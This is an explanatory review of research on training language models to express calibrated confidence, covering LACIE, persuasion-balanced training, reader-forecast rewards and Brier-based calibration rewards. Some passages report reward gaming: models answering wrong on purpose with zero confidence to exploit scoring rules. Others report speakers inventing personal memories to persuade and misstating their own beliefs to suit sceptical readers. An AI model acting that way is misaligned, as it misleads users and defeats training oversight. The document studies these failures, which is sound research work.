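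Before training, the listener could hardly tell the base models' right answers from their wrong ones. With LACIE, the base models' AUROC was on average 20.7 points higher than with no training and 13.3 points higher than with correctness training (a point is 0.01). Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by an average of 7.8 points.

The most important comparison is with correctness training, because it shows what the listener adds. For the chat version of Llama3-8B, AUROC was barely higher with LACIE (0.72) than with correctness training (0.71), and ECE was no better. But recall, the share of right answers that the listener accepts, was 0.83 with LACIE and 0.56 with correctness training, so the LACIE speaker was less likely to sound too unsure when it was right.

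An alternative that needs no training is to ask a model for a probability along with its answer, as Katherine Tian and colleagues proposed in 2023. LACIE had little advantage over this on the chat version of Llama3-70B. The stated probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.69, an ECE of 0.09 and a recall of 0.97, while LACIE gave 0.70, 0.15 and 0.87. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that the stated probabilities cluster near 0% and 100%, which can make ECE look better when a model is usually right. But the case for training is still much weaker for this model than for the chat version of Mistral-7B, where LACIE reached an AUROC of 0.79 and asking for a probability reached 0.73.

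### How much comes from declining to answer

Every response in the training data contained an answer, yet the trained base models declined to answer between a quarter and a third of the test questions. Training them to use phrases like "I'm only guessing" apparently also made them more likely to say "I don't know".

The models chose fairly well which questions to skip. The untrained Mistral-7B was right on 33% of the questions that the trained version skipped and on 62% of the others. When asked each question 40 times, the untrained model also gave more varied answers to the skipped ones. Llama3-70B chose less well, since its untrained version was right on 47% of the questions that the trained version skipped. This is possibly because the ten sampled responses came from Mistral-7B in every experiment, so the Llama models learned when to express doubt from another model's mistakes.

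| Base model | Right, as a share of all questions: before, after | Right, as a share of questions answered: before, after | Questions answered, correctness training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 55%, 45% | 59%, 60% | 61% |
| Llama3-8B | 49%, 39% | 56%, 61% | 64% |
| Llama3-70B | 58%, 46% | 66%, 69% | 78% |

Abstaining is often better than making a confident mistake, but it makes the calibration results harder to interpret. The ECE figures exclude abstentions, so they compare an untrained speaker on nearly all the questions with a trained one on an easier subset.

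Abstention also explains much of the drop in false acceptances, which fell from about 250 to 109 for Mistral-7B. The trained speaker skipped roughly 250 questions, and the untrained one had answered about 170 of those incorrectly. If the listener had accepted half of those incorrect answers, abstention would account for 85 of the 141 false acceptances that disappeared. The rest would come from better wording. The paper doesn't separate the two effects, and a model could learn to abstain without any listener.

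Another weakness is that the same listener, Mistral-7B, labelled the training responses, helped choose which version of the speaker to keep, and scored the result. A speaker that had merely learned Mistral's quirks would also have done well. With Llama3-8B as the training listener instead, the Mistral-7B speaker's AUROC reached 0.65, compared with 0.74 with the original listener and 0.54 before training. This is some evidence that the method works with another listener, but it is unclear which model scored the new speaker.

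### The human test

The researchers chose 100 TriviaQA questions, half of which Mistral-7B had answered correctly before LACIE training. They showed five annotators the model's answers from before and after the training, presenting each as a teammate's answer in a trivia game, and the annotators decided whether to accept it. Removing questions whose answers the annotators already knew left 79 items for the model before training and 78 for the model after it.

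| | Untrained | LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

People accepted 17 wrong answers from the trained speaker, compared with 32 from the untrained one, a statistically significant drop of 47%. As a share of each speaker's wrong answers, acceptances fell from 76% to 41%. This is the best evidence for LACIE, since it shows that at least some of the wording the speaker learned has the same effect on people as on Mistral.

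The sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. If we treat the answers as independent, a 95% confidence interval for that 35-point fall runs from roughly 15 to 55 points. The finding that people still accepted right answers is less certain. Their acceptance rate went from 84% to 81%, but with only 37 right answers in each group, a fall of 20 points would also be consistent with the data. With the simulated listener, the corresponding figure for the same model fell further, from 0.76 to 0.55, although it counts abstentions against the speaker.

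The choice of annotators may also have helped. To qualify, they had to give the expected response to four practice items, two with confident answers and two with clearly unconfident ones. This test selects people who use tone much as the simulated listener does. They were also told that wrongly rejecting an answer was better than wrongly accepting one. An ordinary reader might pay less attention to a hedge.

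LACIE's training was in English and its annotators were all in the United States, but readers of other languages may respond differently. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) had bilingual people judge answers in two languages. It estimated the risk of overreliance by multiplying how often people relied on strongly worded answers by how often those answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, this risk was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English.

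### Truthfulness, tone and invented memories

The researchers also tested Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Separate judge models rated whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative.

| Speaker | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Correctness only | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| LACIE | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Non-answers count as truthful on this benchmark but usually score zero for informativeness. They can't explain most of the improvement, because only 10% of the LACIE speaker's answers were uninformative, while truthfulness rose by 28 points. Hedged answers probably contributed too, since "I think it might be" is harder to call false than a flat assertion.

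A LACIE speaker also learns to sound more certain when it is right. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained Mistral-7B answered correctly, claimed 100% confidence and gave "Duh" as its rationale. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues worry that people may find this rude. A more serious concern is that an authoritative tone helps readers only as long as the speaker's confidence matches its accuracy. If the speaker is overconfident on a new subject, the training will make its wrong answers more persuasive.

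The invented memories are a problem even when the answer is right. One answer from the untrained speaker included a memory of reading about Pearl Harbor in school, and the researchers found such backstories both before and after training. The ranking puts right answers that the listener accepts at the top, even if a fabrication persuaded the listener. LACIE can therefore encourage fabrications in right answers, though it may reduce them in wrong ones. A speaker that fabricates in this way is well calibrated about its answer but, in the strict sense of honesty, dishonest about its reasons. The researchers suggest that extra preference pairs could penalise such statements, but they didn't test this.

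### A retraining by other researchers

In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) retrained LACIE to compare it with their own method. They trained three newer models on HotpotQA, whose questions usually take several steps to answer, and tested them on HotpotQA and four other datasets. They asked each model to state its confidence, either as a percentage or as high, medium or low. The table gives averages over the five datasets, before and after LACIE.

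| Model | ECE, percentages | AUROC, percentages | AUROC, high/medium/low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.59, 0.62 | 0.57, 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38, 0.34 | 0.62, 0.65 | 0.55, 0.53 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.44, 0.37 | 0.52, 0.58 | 0.52, 0.53 |

The gains on percentages are much smaller than in the original paper, and for two of the three models the confidence words became less informative. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC of Llama-3.1-8B's confidence words fell from 0.55 to 0.39. A score below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones, so a trained speaker could mislead people on subjects outside its training. Scoring the stated percentage directly, without a listener, gave average AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.69 for percentages.

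This is not a full replication, because no listener judged the answers. LACIE trains the overall impression an answer makes, and a model could improve at that without getting better at choosing a number. Li and colleagues also criticise LACIE for relying on a model to judge which responses sound confident, since the model's judgements may be inaccurate. The human test only partly answers that objection. It shows that the labels were good enough to help some people on trivia questions, but not that they would be good enough elsewhere.

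### Training the listener to resist and accept persuasion

LACIE trains the speaker to use the listener's credulity responsibly, without changing how credulous the listener is. The same three researchers, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), then worked on the listener in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They trained models to keep right answers under pressure and give up wrong ones when corrected, a method they call persuasion-balanced training.

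Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B discussed TriviaQA questions for up to four turns. A model was prompted either to persuade by logic, emotion or credibility, or to respond in an accepting or resistant way. The program generated a reply for each prompt, so every conversation branched into a tree. A reply's score is the sum of the scores of the replies directly below it, plus one point if its own answer is right.

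For example, suppose a model keeps its right answer and both replies that follow are also right. If the conversation ends there, its reply scores 3. If it instead gives in to a wrong answer and one of the two following replies is right, its reply scores 1. DPO then trains the model to prefer the first reply. The researchers kept only pairs whose replies gave different answers, and used equal numbers of examples of resisting and accepting.

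They compared this with training on only one kind of example. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B. Half the test conversations pushed the model away from a right answer, and the other half offered it a correction. In a separate test, an adversary argued for misinformation over several rounds.

| Training | Right after pressure to drop a right answer | Right after a correction | Average | Adopts misinformation |
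|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% | 58% | 61% |
| Accepting only | 42% | 66% | 54% | 86% |
| Resisting only | 51% | 14% | 32% | 15% |
| Both | 80% | 69% | 75% | 23% |

A model trained only to resist did best against the adversary, but it rejected nearly every correction, and in some runs it stopped answering questions. A test of resistance alone would not have shown that the model was rejecting corrections. Balanced training also kept the model from giving way when a user simply expressed doubt. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, while the model with balanced training stayed at 73%.

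The training also made discussions between models more reliable. When a 70B model without this training discussed questions with an 8B model, the team's accuracy dropped by 8.7 points if the 70B model answered first, because it then received the first counterargument. With balanced training, the speaking order mattered much less.

To find out what made a trained listener change its answer, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the decisions of Llama-3.1-8B. The inputs were the probabilities the listener gave to its own answer and to the alternative, how confident each speaker sounded, and whether the alternative was right. Only the two probabilities had a significant effect, and on their own they predicted 96% of the decisions. The listener tended to switch when it gave the alternative a higher probability than its own answer.

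This listener is almost the opposite of LACIE's, which judges only tone, without seeing the answer. Because it ignores tone, it is hard to fool with overclaiming, but it misses honest warnings that the speaker is guessing. It also needs some knowledge of its own, which people who consult a model often lack. Neither paper trains a careful speaker and a careful listener together.

The persuasion study records only the model's answers, so it can't show whether the model's beliefs changed or it only expressed agreement. This limit also matters for honesty. The researchers also warn that a model that resists persuasion may be harder to control.

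### Listeners that follow the speaker's reasoning

Stengel-Eskin and Bansal later helped extend the idea from short answers to reasoning. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model's written reasoning reflect how it reaches its answer, a property called faithfulness. The speaker solves a problem, and the program cuts off the speaker's reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of the lines. Three listener models each continue from all three points to an answer. The speaker earns a point for each of the nine continuations that ends in the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

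The researchers tested faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as a user's guess at the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint as the reason. They trained two open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The Qwen3-14B figures are averages over four sets of reasoning problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Admits using the hint |
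|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 63.6% |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| Agreement by RL, correctness in a separate step | 53.0% | 68.4% |

Rewarding agreement alone made the reasoning more faithful but the answers less accurate, as one might expect from a reward that doesn't use ground truth. More surprisingly, adding correctness to the same reward made the model worse on both measures than it was without training. The researchers then trained for agreement first and trained a small add-on to the model on the final answers alone. This avoided the usual trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy, and improved each modestly, by about two points.

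This failure may not carry over to LACIE. LACIE ranks answers by both correctness and the listener's response, but it credits the speaker only when the listener judges the answer correctly, while Sivakumaran and colleagues also gave credit for agreement on a wrong answer. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) supports the idea that this difference matters. Its speaker reasons about which image people prefer, and a fixed listener reads the reasoning with the final answer removed. The speaker earns half a point for choosing the right image, plus a bonus based on how far the listener's probability for that image exceeds one-half, so the bonus never rewards belief in a wrong answer. This combined reward improved accuracy over RL without a listener, including on unfamiliar data. The tasks differ too much for a clean comparison with Sivakumaran and colleagues' results.

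## Rewarding long answers by the forecasts their readers make

LACIE trains a model on whether a listener accepts its answers, and it handles short answers that make one claim. A paragraph can make a dozen claims, each with its own chance of being wrong, so a reader can't sensibly accept or reject the whole. Band and colleagues instead score the predictions a reader makes after reading the paragraph, so nobody has to grade the paragraph itself.

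### Calibration for a particular reader

Suppose a doctor asks a model for a note about a patient and later has to diagnose the patient. After reading the note, the doctor might give condition A a probability of 80% and condition B a probability of 20%, which Band and colleagues call a forecast. They define a speaker as linguistically calibrated for a given reader if the forecasts the reader makes from its text are calibrated.

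How demanding this is depends on the kind of calibration. Confidence calibration concerns only the reader's top answer. For every probability β, it requires that

Pr(top answer is right | the reader gives it probability β) = β.

Distribution calibration covers the whole forecast, so among all the cases where the doctor puts 80% on A and 20% on B, A must be right in 80% and B in 20%. Expected calibration error (ECE), as Band and colleagues compute it, measures only confidence calibration.

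### Why calibrated forecasts help with decisions

A reader with calibrated forecasts can correctly estimate the expected loss from a decision. Suppose a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1 and ordering more tests has a loss of 0.3. A doctor who is 60% sure of condition A expects a loss of 0.4 from diagnosing it, so ordering tests is better. If the note had flatly asserted A and left the doctor 95% sure, the doctor would have expected a loss of only 0.05 and diagnosed A. The actual loss would still have averaged 0.4.

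Band and colleagues rely on a general version of this result, which Shengjia Zhao and colleagues proved in 2021. People with calibrated forecasts estimate their average losses correctly and can't reduce them by acting as if the stakes were different. Distribution calibration guarantees both for every kind of decision, and confidence calibration guarantees both for choices like the doctor's, between naming an answer and saying "I don't know".

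The guarantee covers making the best use of a forecast, but the forecast may still be poor, as when a speaker leaves its readers equally sure of every answer. The training reward, a log score, also gives the speaker a higher score for knowing more and for separating its good answers from its bad ones.

### Turning eight drafts into one paragraph

Llama 2 7B, the small open model that Band and colleagues trained, rarely expresses doubt when it writes a paragraph. RL can only reinforce what a model already does sometimes, so the researchers first taught Llama to state its confidence. They took 10,000 questions from TriviaQA and had a larger model turn each into a request, such as "Write a paragraph about the type of creature that a tanager is". Llama wrote eight drafts for each request. Claude 2, an Anthropic model, then summarised the drafts in one paragraph, with confidence statements based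 on how often each claim appeared. If six of the eight drafts named the same book, the summary might give that book a 75% chance of being correct. The researchers then trained Llama to write such summaries without first writing the drafts.

Some evidence suggests that models need this kind of help. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether models can describe the range of answers they would give to a question. They took a new answer from the model, hid one word, and had a judge model predict that word twice, once after reading the model's summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers. A good summary leads to nearly the same prediction as the samples. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, the average gap between the two predictions was 91 for a plain answer, 96 when the model reasoned about the possibilities first, and 84 when it summarised 20 of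 its own samples (lower is better). Most of the other models showed the same pattern, including those trained to reason.

But the frequency of a claim shows only how consistent the speaker is. If Llama repeats a misconception in all eight drafts, the summary will present it as certain. Correcting this requires the ground truth, which the RL stage supplies.

### The simulated reader and the reward

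In the RL stage, the speaker writes a paragraph in response to a request. The reader sees the paragraph and the original question and forecasts the answer. Asking Claude for every forecast would have been slow, so Band and colleagues trained two smaller models to imitate it. One lists every answer the paragraph suggests, and the other gives each a probability. Any answer not on the list gets a probability of zero. The researchers argue that forecasting from the paragraph is much easier than knowing the answer, because a reader can often copy a stated percentage.

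The second model rates each answer separately, so its probabilities may not add up to 1. A speaker could exploit this with text that makes several incompatible answers all look likely. The reward therefore includes a normalisation term, which subtracts λ times the distance between the total and 1. Multiplying every probability by a factor *Z* raises the log score by ln *Z*, which is never more than *Z* − 1, so inflation can't pay when λ is above 1. Band and colleagues used λ = 5. The full reward is

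ln *p* − 5 × |1 − total| + 5 − 0.1 × ln(*r*),

where *p* is the reader's probability for the true answer and *r* is how many times likelier the paragraph has become since the RL stage began. The last term is the KL penalty. The researchers found that adding the constant 5 made the speaker less prone to exploit the reward.

One of the trained speaker's paragraphs is about the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's barrel of apples. It gives a 75% chance to *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% to *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* and 5% to another book. Suppose the reader copies these figures, so its probabilities add up to 1, and the paragraph is now 20 times as likely as before, which gives a KL penalty of 0.30. The table shows the reward for each possible correct answer.

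| True answer | Reader's probability | Log score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Treasure Island* (the actual answer) | 0.75 | −0.29 | 4.41 |
| *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* | 0.15 | −1.90 | 2.80 |
| *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* | 0.05 | −3.00 | 1.70 |
| A book the paragraph doesn't name | 0 | −9.21 | −4.51 |

Band and colleagues keep *p* at or above 0.0001 so that the penalty stays finite. This minimum gives the −9.21 in the last row. If the stated percentages are accurate, the paragraph has an expected log score of −1.11. Simply asserting *Treasure Island* would score 0 when right and −9.21 when wrong, for an average of −2.30.

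*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, shows that a log score with a floor like this is no longer strictly proper, because a forecaster who thinks the chance of being wrong is below the floor scores better by reporting complete certainty. With a floor of 0.0001, this affects only almost certain claims, so it hardly matters for trivia.

A more important limit is that each paragraph is scored on only one question, and the speaker can tell from the request which question that is. The speaker therefore has little direct incentive to be careful in the rest of the paragraph.

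### Results

For comparison, Band and colleagues used RL on the same questions to train another copy of Llama to write paragraphs that contain the right answer. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then ECE. The speaker was trained only on TriviaQA. Jeopardy is another set of trivia questions, SciQ has science exam questions, and BioASQ has biomedical questions written by experts.

| Test | Factuality training | Draft summaries only | Draft summaries, then RL |
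|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63%, 0.37 | 61%, 0.17 | 65%, 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 60%, 0.40 | 57%, 0.16 | 60%, 0.12 |
| Jeopardy | 64%, 0.36 | 62%, 0.16 | 66%, 0.09 |
| SciQ | 56%, 0.44 | 55%, 0.31 | 57%, 0.21 |
| BioASQ | 38%, 0.62 | 39%, 0.39 | 39%, 0.34 |
| Biographies | 40%, 0.60 | 44%, 0.30 | 47%, 0.27 |

In every test, the fully trained speaker was about as accurate as the factuality-trained one or more accurate, and its ECE was much lower. But the ECE comparison overstates its advantage. The factuality-trained speaker hardly ever expresses doubt, so the researchers fixed its confidence at 1 in the simulated tests, which makes its ECE exactly one minus its accuracy. On TriviaQA, adding "I'm 63% sure" to each of the factuality-trained speaker's answers would have brought its ECE close to zero.

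Comparisons with other speakers that express doubt are more informative. RL improved accuracy and ECE over the draft summaries alone in every row, although the gains on BioASQ were small. On TriviaQA, the final speaker's ECE of 0.108 matched the 0.112 achieved by writing eight new drafts for each request and having Claude summarise them, which takes far more compute. GPT-4 was much more accurate, at 78%, but its ECE was 0.21 when the researchers only asked it to include probabilities. With example summaries to imitate, it reached 80% accuracy and an ECE of 0.12.

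To check that the speaker wasn't giving every answer the same confidence, Band and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence. On TriviaQA, the speaker's answers covered a wide range of confidence, and their accuracy stayed close to that confidence. Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar subjects. If all of the calibration error on BioASQ was overconfidence, readers were on average about 73% sure of answers that were right 39% of the time.

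In the biography test, which measures calibration throughout a paragraph, Claude split paragraphs about 500 people into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Confidence in these claims was far better calibrated than after training for factuality, even though the speaker had never trained on biographies. Part of the gain in accuracy probably comes from vagueness, since Band and colleagues note that their speakers make more claims that are correct but imprecise.

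The test with human readers shows only that careful, literal readers extract roughly the intended confidence from these paragraphs, not how an ordinary person would use them to make a decision. The researchers told annotators to read the paragraphs literally, and selected 15 of 117 candidates using examples with unambiguous confidence statements. They later dropped five whose judgements had stopped agreeing with Claude's. The annotators could also see the correct answer, because they had to mark whether the paragraph's top answer was right.

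### Honest words or accurate effects

Because the reward depends only on the reader's belief, it can favour a speaker that misstates its own belief. Suppose a reader subtracts 15 points from every stated probability, perhaps because other chatbots have exaggerated. A speaker that believes an answer has a 60% chance of being right then does best by saying 75%. The table gives the speaker's expected log scores with this reader and with one who takes stated probabilities literally.

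| Message | Reader who subtracts 15 points | Literal reader |
|---|---|---|
| "60%" | −0.72 | −0.67 |
| "75%" | −0.67 | −0.73 |

A speaker that says "75%" gives the sceptical reader an accurate belief by misreporting its own, which is dishonest in the strict sense. Exaggeration also can't always make the reader's belief accurate. A speaker that is 95% sure can't raise this reader's belief above 85%, whatever figure it gives.

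The exaggeration is arguably harmless because the reader ends up right. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that it can even help. Participants answered questions such as which city a photograph shows, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then revise their answers. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, standing in for an AI system, and was roughly calibrated. The researchers modelled how people respond to advice and used the model to find the confidence levels that would lead to the best final answers, which were higher than the true ones. In a test on two tasks with new participants in the UK, people who saw the exaggerated levels were right 5.2 percentage points more often than those who saw the original levels.

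That result depends on the advice being more accurate than the people who received it. On the art task, for example, the advice was right 90% of the time, while people without it were right 64% of the time. Participants ignored the advice about half the time, so exaggeration pushed them towards a source they should have trusted more. With worse advice, exaggeration would push them towards mistakes. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use. They also note that people may adapt to modified advice over time, which their experiment didn't test.

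The alternative is to train the speaker's words to match its belief, however readers interpret them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this by adding hedges that reflect how much a model's answers vary, while trying to leave the answers unchanged. This kind of honesty doesn't protect readers from the speaker's errors. Band and colleagues' summaries of a model's drafts have the same aim and weakness. The RL stage can correct the weakness, but only by making the words match the drafts less closely. If the speaker's claims are right 75% of the time when all eight drafts agree, RL will push it to say "75%". Whether that is honest depends on whether we take the speaker's belief to be the agreement among its drafts or its best estimate after learning how unreliable that agreement is.

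In Band and colleagues' experiments, honest statements rarely conflicted with accurate reader forecasts, because the speaker mostly used percentages and the readers took them literally. Keeping the words literal seems safer for a speaker with many readers, because people can learn from experience what "60%" means only if the speaker doesn't adjust the figure to each audience.

### Readers who differ

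A single text often can't make every reader calibrated. If half the readers subtract 15 points from the stated probability and half take it literally, a speaker with a 60% belief gets its best average score by saying about 67%. The literal readers then believe 67% and the others 52%, so neither group is calibrated.

Words are less precise than percentages. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that people could reasonably read "I believe the answer is apple" as 30% or 70% confidence, and then treats the average reading as correct. Averaging can hide serious errors. If half the readers take a phrase to mean 30% and the other half 70%, the average of 50% may match the speaker's accuracy even though every reader is off by 20 percentage points.

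Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, represent disagreement among readers by describing each statement with a distribution of perceived confidence. The mean gives the typical reading, and the concentration shows how closely readers agree. Their method adjusts the mean to match past accuracy, looks up hedging phrases that produce a similar distribution, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. This improved calibration by up to 58% in their tests. Their measure of error also penalises a confident mistake more when readers agree in believing it.

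The method changes only the mean, because no amount of disagreement is obviously the right target. An ambiguous hedge may therefore stay ambiguous. Yeh and colleagues also built their list of phrases from the judgements of several language models, which may not disagree in the same way people do.

Readers also differ in what they already know. Band and colleagues had good reason to tell their readers to ignore prior knowledge, since a reader who already knew the answer would give the speaker the same reward for any paragraph. But real readers combine a text with their own evidence, which can make their forecasts miscalibrated even if the text is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a note gives condition A a 60% chance and condition B 40%, and the doctor reading it has just one reason of their own to prefer either, a piece of evidence that favours A by three to one. If that evidence is independent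 of the speaker's, combining the two gives A a probability of 82%. But if it comes from the same test result that the speaker used, it adds nothing, and the probability should stay at 60%. To avoid counting the result twice, the doctor needs to know the reasons behind the speaker's confidence. A reward based on readers with no knowledge of their own doesn't encourage the speaker to give those reasons.

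### Rewards closer to real decisions

In later work, *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024) apply the idea more directly to decisions, using systems that look up documents before answering. They object that Band and colleagues' method needs three fine-tuned models and an unstable form of RL, and that it doesn't directly cover answers based on retrieved documents. In one test, adding such documents made a model more accurate but also more overconfident.

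Jang and colleagues train a separate model, rather than the speaker, to predict whether a user who relies on a document will decide correctly. For each document, the speaker writes guidance, a simulated user answers the question ten times, and the share of correct answers becomes the training target. For a new request, the system retrieves 20 documents, uses the one with the highest predicted chance of success, and shows the user that chance alongside the guidance. On HotpotQA, this gave 42% accuracy with an ECE of 0.11, compared with 39% and 0.25 for the better of two methods that rank documents by relevance. The ECE comparison is a little unfair because relevance scores aren't meant to be probabilities.

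They also varied how randomly the simulated user answered, to represent differences in caution or haste. A predictor not given the level of randomness became overconfident about the more erratic users. Randomness only crudely represents how people differ, but the result supports defining calibration for a particular reader.

*RLHS* (2025) collects feedback on an answer only after showing a simulated outcome of the user's decision, so advice that sounds good but leads to a bad choice gets a low rating. In a human study, participants who had learned the consequences were significantly more satisfied with a model trained this way than with one trained on immediate feedback. Decision outcomes are closer to what users care about than trivia questions are, but the method depends on a model simulating those outcomes accurately.

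Other methods drop part of Band and colleagues' design. *LoVeC* (2025) uses RL on long answers but rewards the stated confidence directly, without a reader. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) keeps a model as judge but removes the ground truth from the reward. The reward is the judge's probability that an answer is correct, which the researchers adjust to match accuracy on labelled examples. During training, though, this works like a reward for persuading the judge, and the probability stays accurate only while the judge remains calibrated on the new answers that training produces.

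## Scoring stated confidence directly, without a listener

The simplest rival to a listener game drops the listener. The model answers a question and states the probability that its answer is right, and a proper scoring rule turns that probability and the ground truth into a reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the formula

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The first term pays for being right, and the second subtracts the Brier score. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR.

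### Why the reward needs two parts

Suppose the speaker is again 60% sure that the Suez Canal opened in 1869. If it gives its confidence as 60%, its reward is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 if the answer is right and −0.6² = −0.36 if the answer is wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it gives 95% instead, the average falls to 0.24.

The Brier penalty alone would also favour "60%" over "95%", but a speaker can avoid the penalty entirely by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0%. The table compares this strategy with sincere attempts under five rewards.

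| Reward | 60% sure, says "60%" | 60% sure, says "95%" | 30% sure, says "30%" | Wrong on purpose, says "0%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier penalty only | −0.24 | −0.36 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty (RLCR) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 0.12 | −0.13 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Correctness and log penalty | −0.07 | −0.63 | −0.31 | 0 |

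Under RLCR, a speaker that honestly reports a probability *p* scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. This is never negative and rises with *p*, so the speaker does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its real confidence. If the penalty is doubled, the honest speaker scores 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is below 50%, so failing on purpose scores higher. With the log penalty, this happens when *p* is below about 65%.

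In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models find this loophole. They trained three small models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B) on two versions of HotpotQA and two collections of math problems. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with some source texts removed, and on the easy problems in DeepMath-103K.

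| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% | 53% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% | 51% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Correctness and log penalty | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

The double penalty cut accuracy by a sixth on easy HotpotQA questions and by half on hard ones, as we'd expect if the model was giving up on the questions it was least sure about. Towards the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward did almost no damage on BigMath, the other mathematics collection. Removing the incentive to fail on purpose doesn't guarantee good training either. A hybrid of the Brier and log scores gives no such incentive, but it still cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath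 problems to 33%.

Another way to close the loophole is to hold the answer fixed while scoring the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) had Llama-3-8B answer TriviaQA questions and then state its confidence from 0 to 10, and applied a log score only to the stated confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The drawback is that this training can't improve the answers.

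Adding a listener doesn't by itself remove the loophole. LACIE ranks a wrong answer the listener rejects as highly as a right answer it accepts, so a speaker could score perfectly by giving wrong answers that are obviously doubtful. Band and colleagues' reward is safer because it depends on the probability the reader assigns to the true answer, and a deliberately wrong paragraph leaves that probability near zero.

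### How well direct scoring works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of them so that the model would often have reason for doubt. They also tested it on six other datasets. For comparison, they trained a classifier to predict whether answers from a model trained for correctness were right.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
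|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The correctness-trained model's stated confidence was apparently near 100% on every question, since its ECE equals its error rate and its AUROC is no better than guessing. RLCR fixed most of this while lowering accuracy by less than one point. The RLCR model's stated confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar datasets, but it was still off by 21 points on average.

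Later studies are less encouraging. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained with RLCR or one of three similar rewards still gave most of their answers high confidence and were overconfident overall. RLCR had the best ECE on familiar data but lost that advantage on new data. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that AUROC fell during ordinary RL with calibration rewards. Supervised training beforehand doubled the number of different confidence values the models tried for each question and improved all the calibration measures.

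*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) shows that a fall in ECE can overstate what a model has learned. A Qwen2.5-7B agent carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation, succeeding at 5.7% of steps. Four Brier-type rewards lowered its average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and much of the fall in ECE came from the agent learning that it usually fails. The agent also learned something about individual cases, since AUROC early in a task rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a control that rewarded only the output format.

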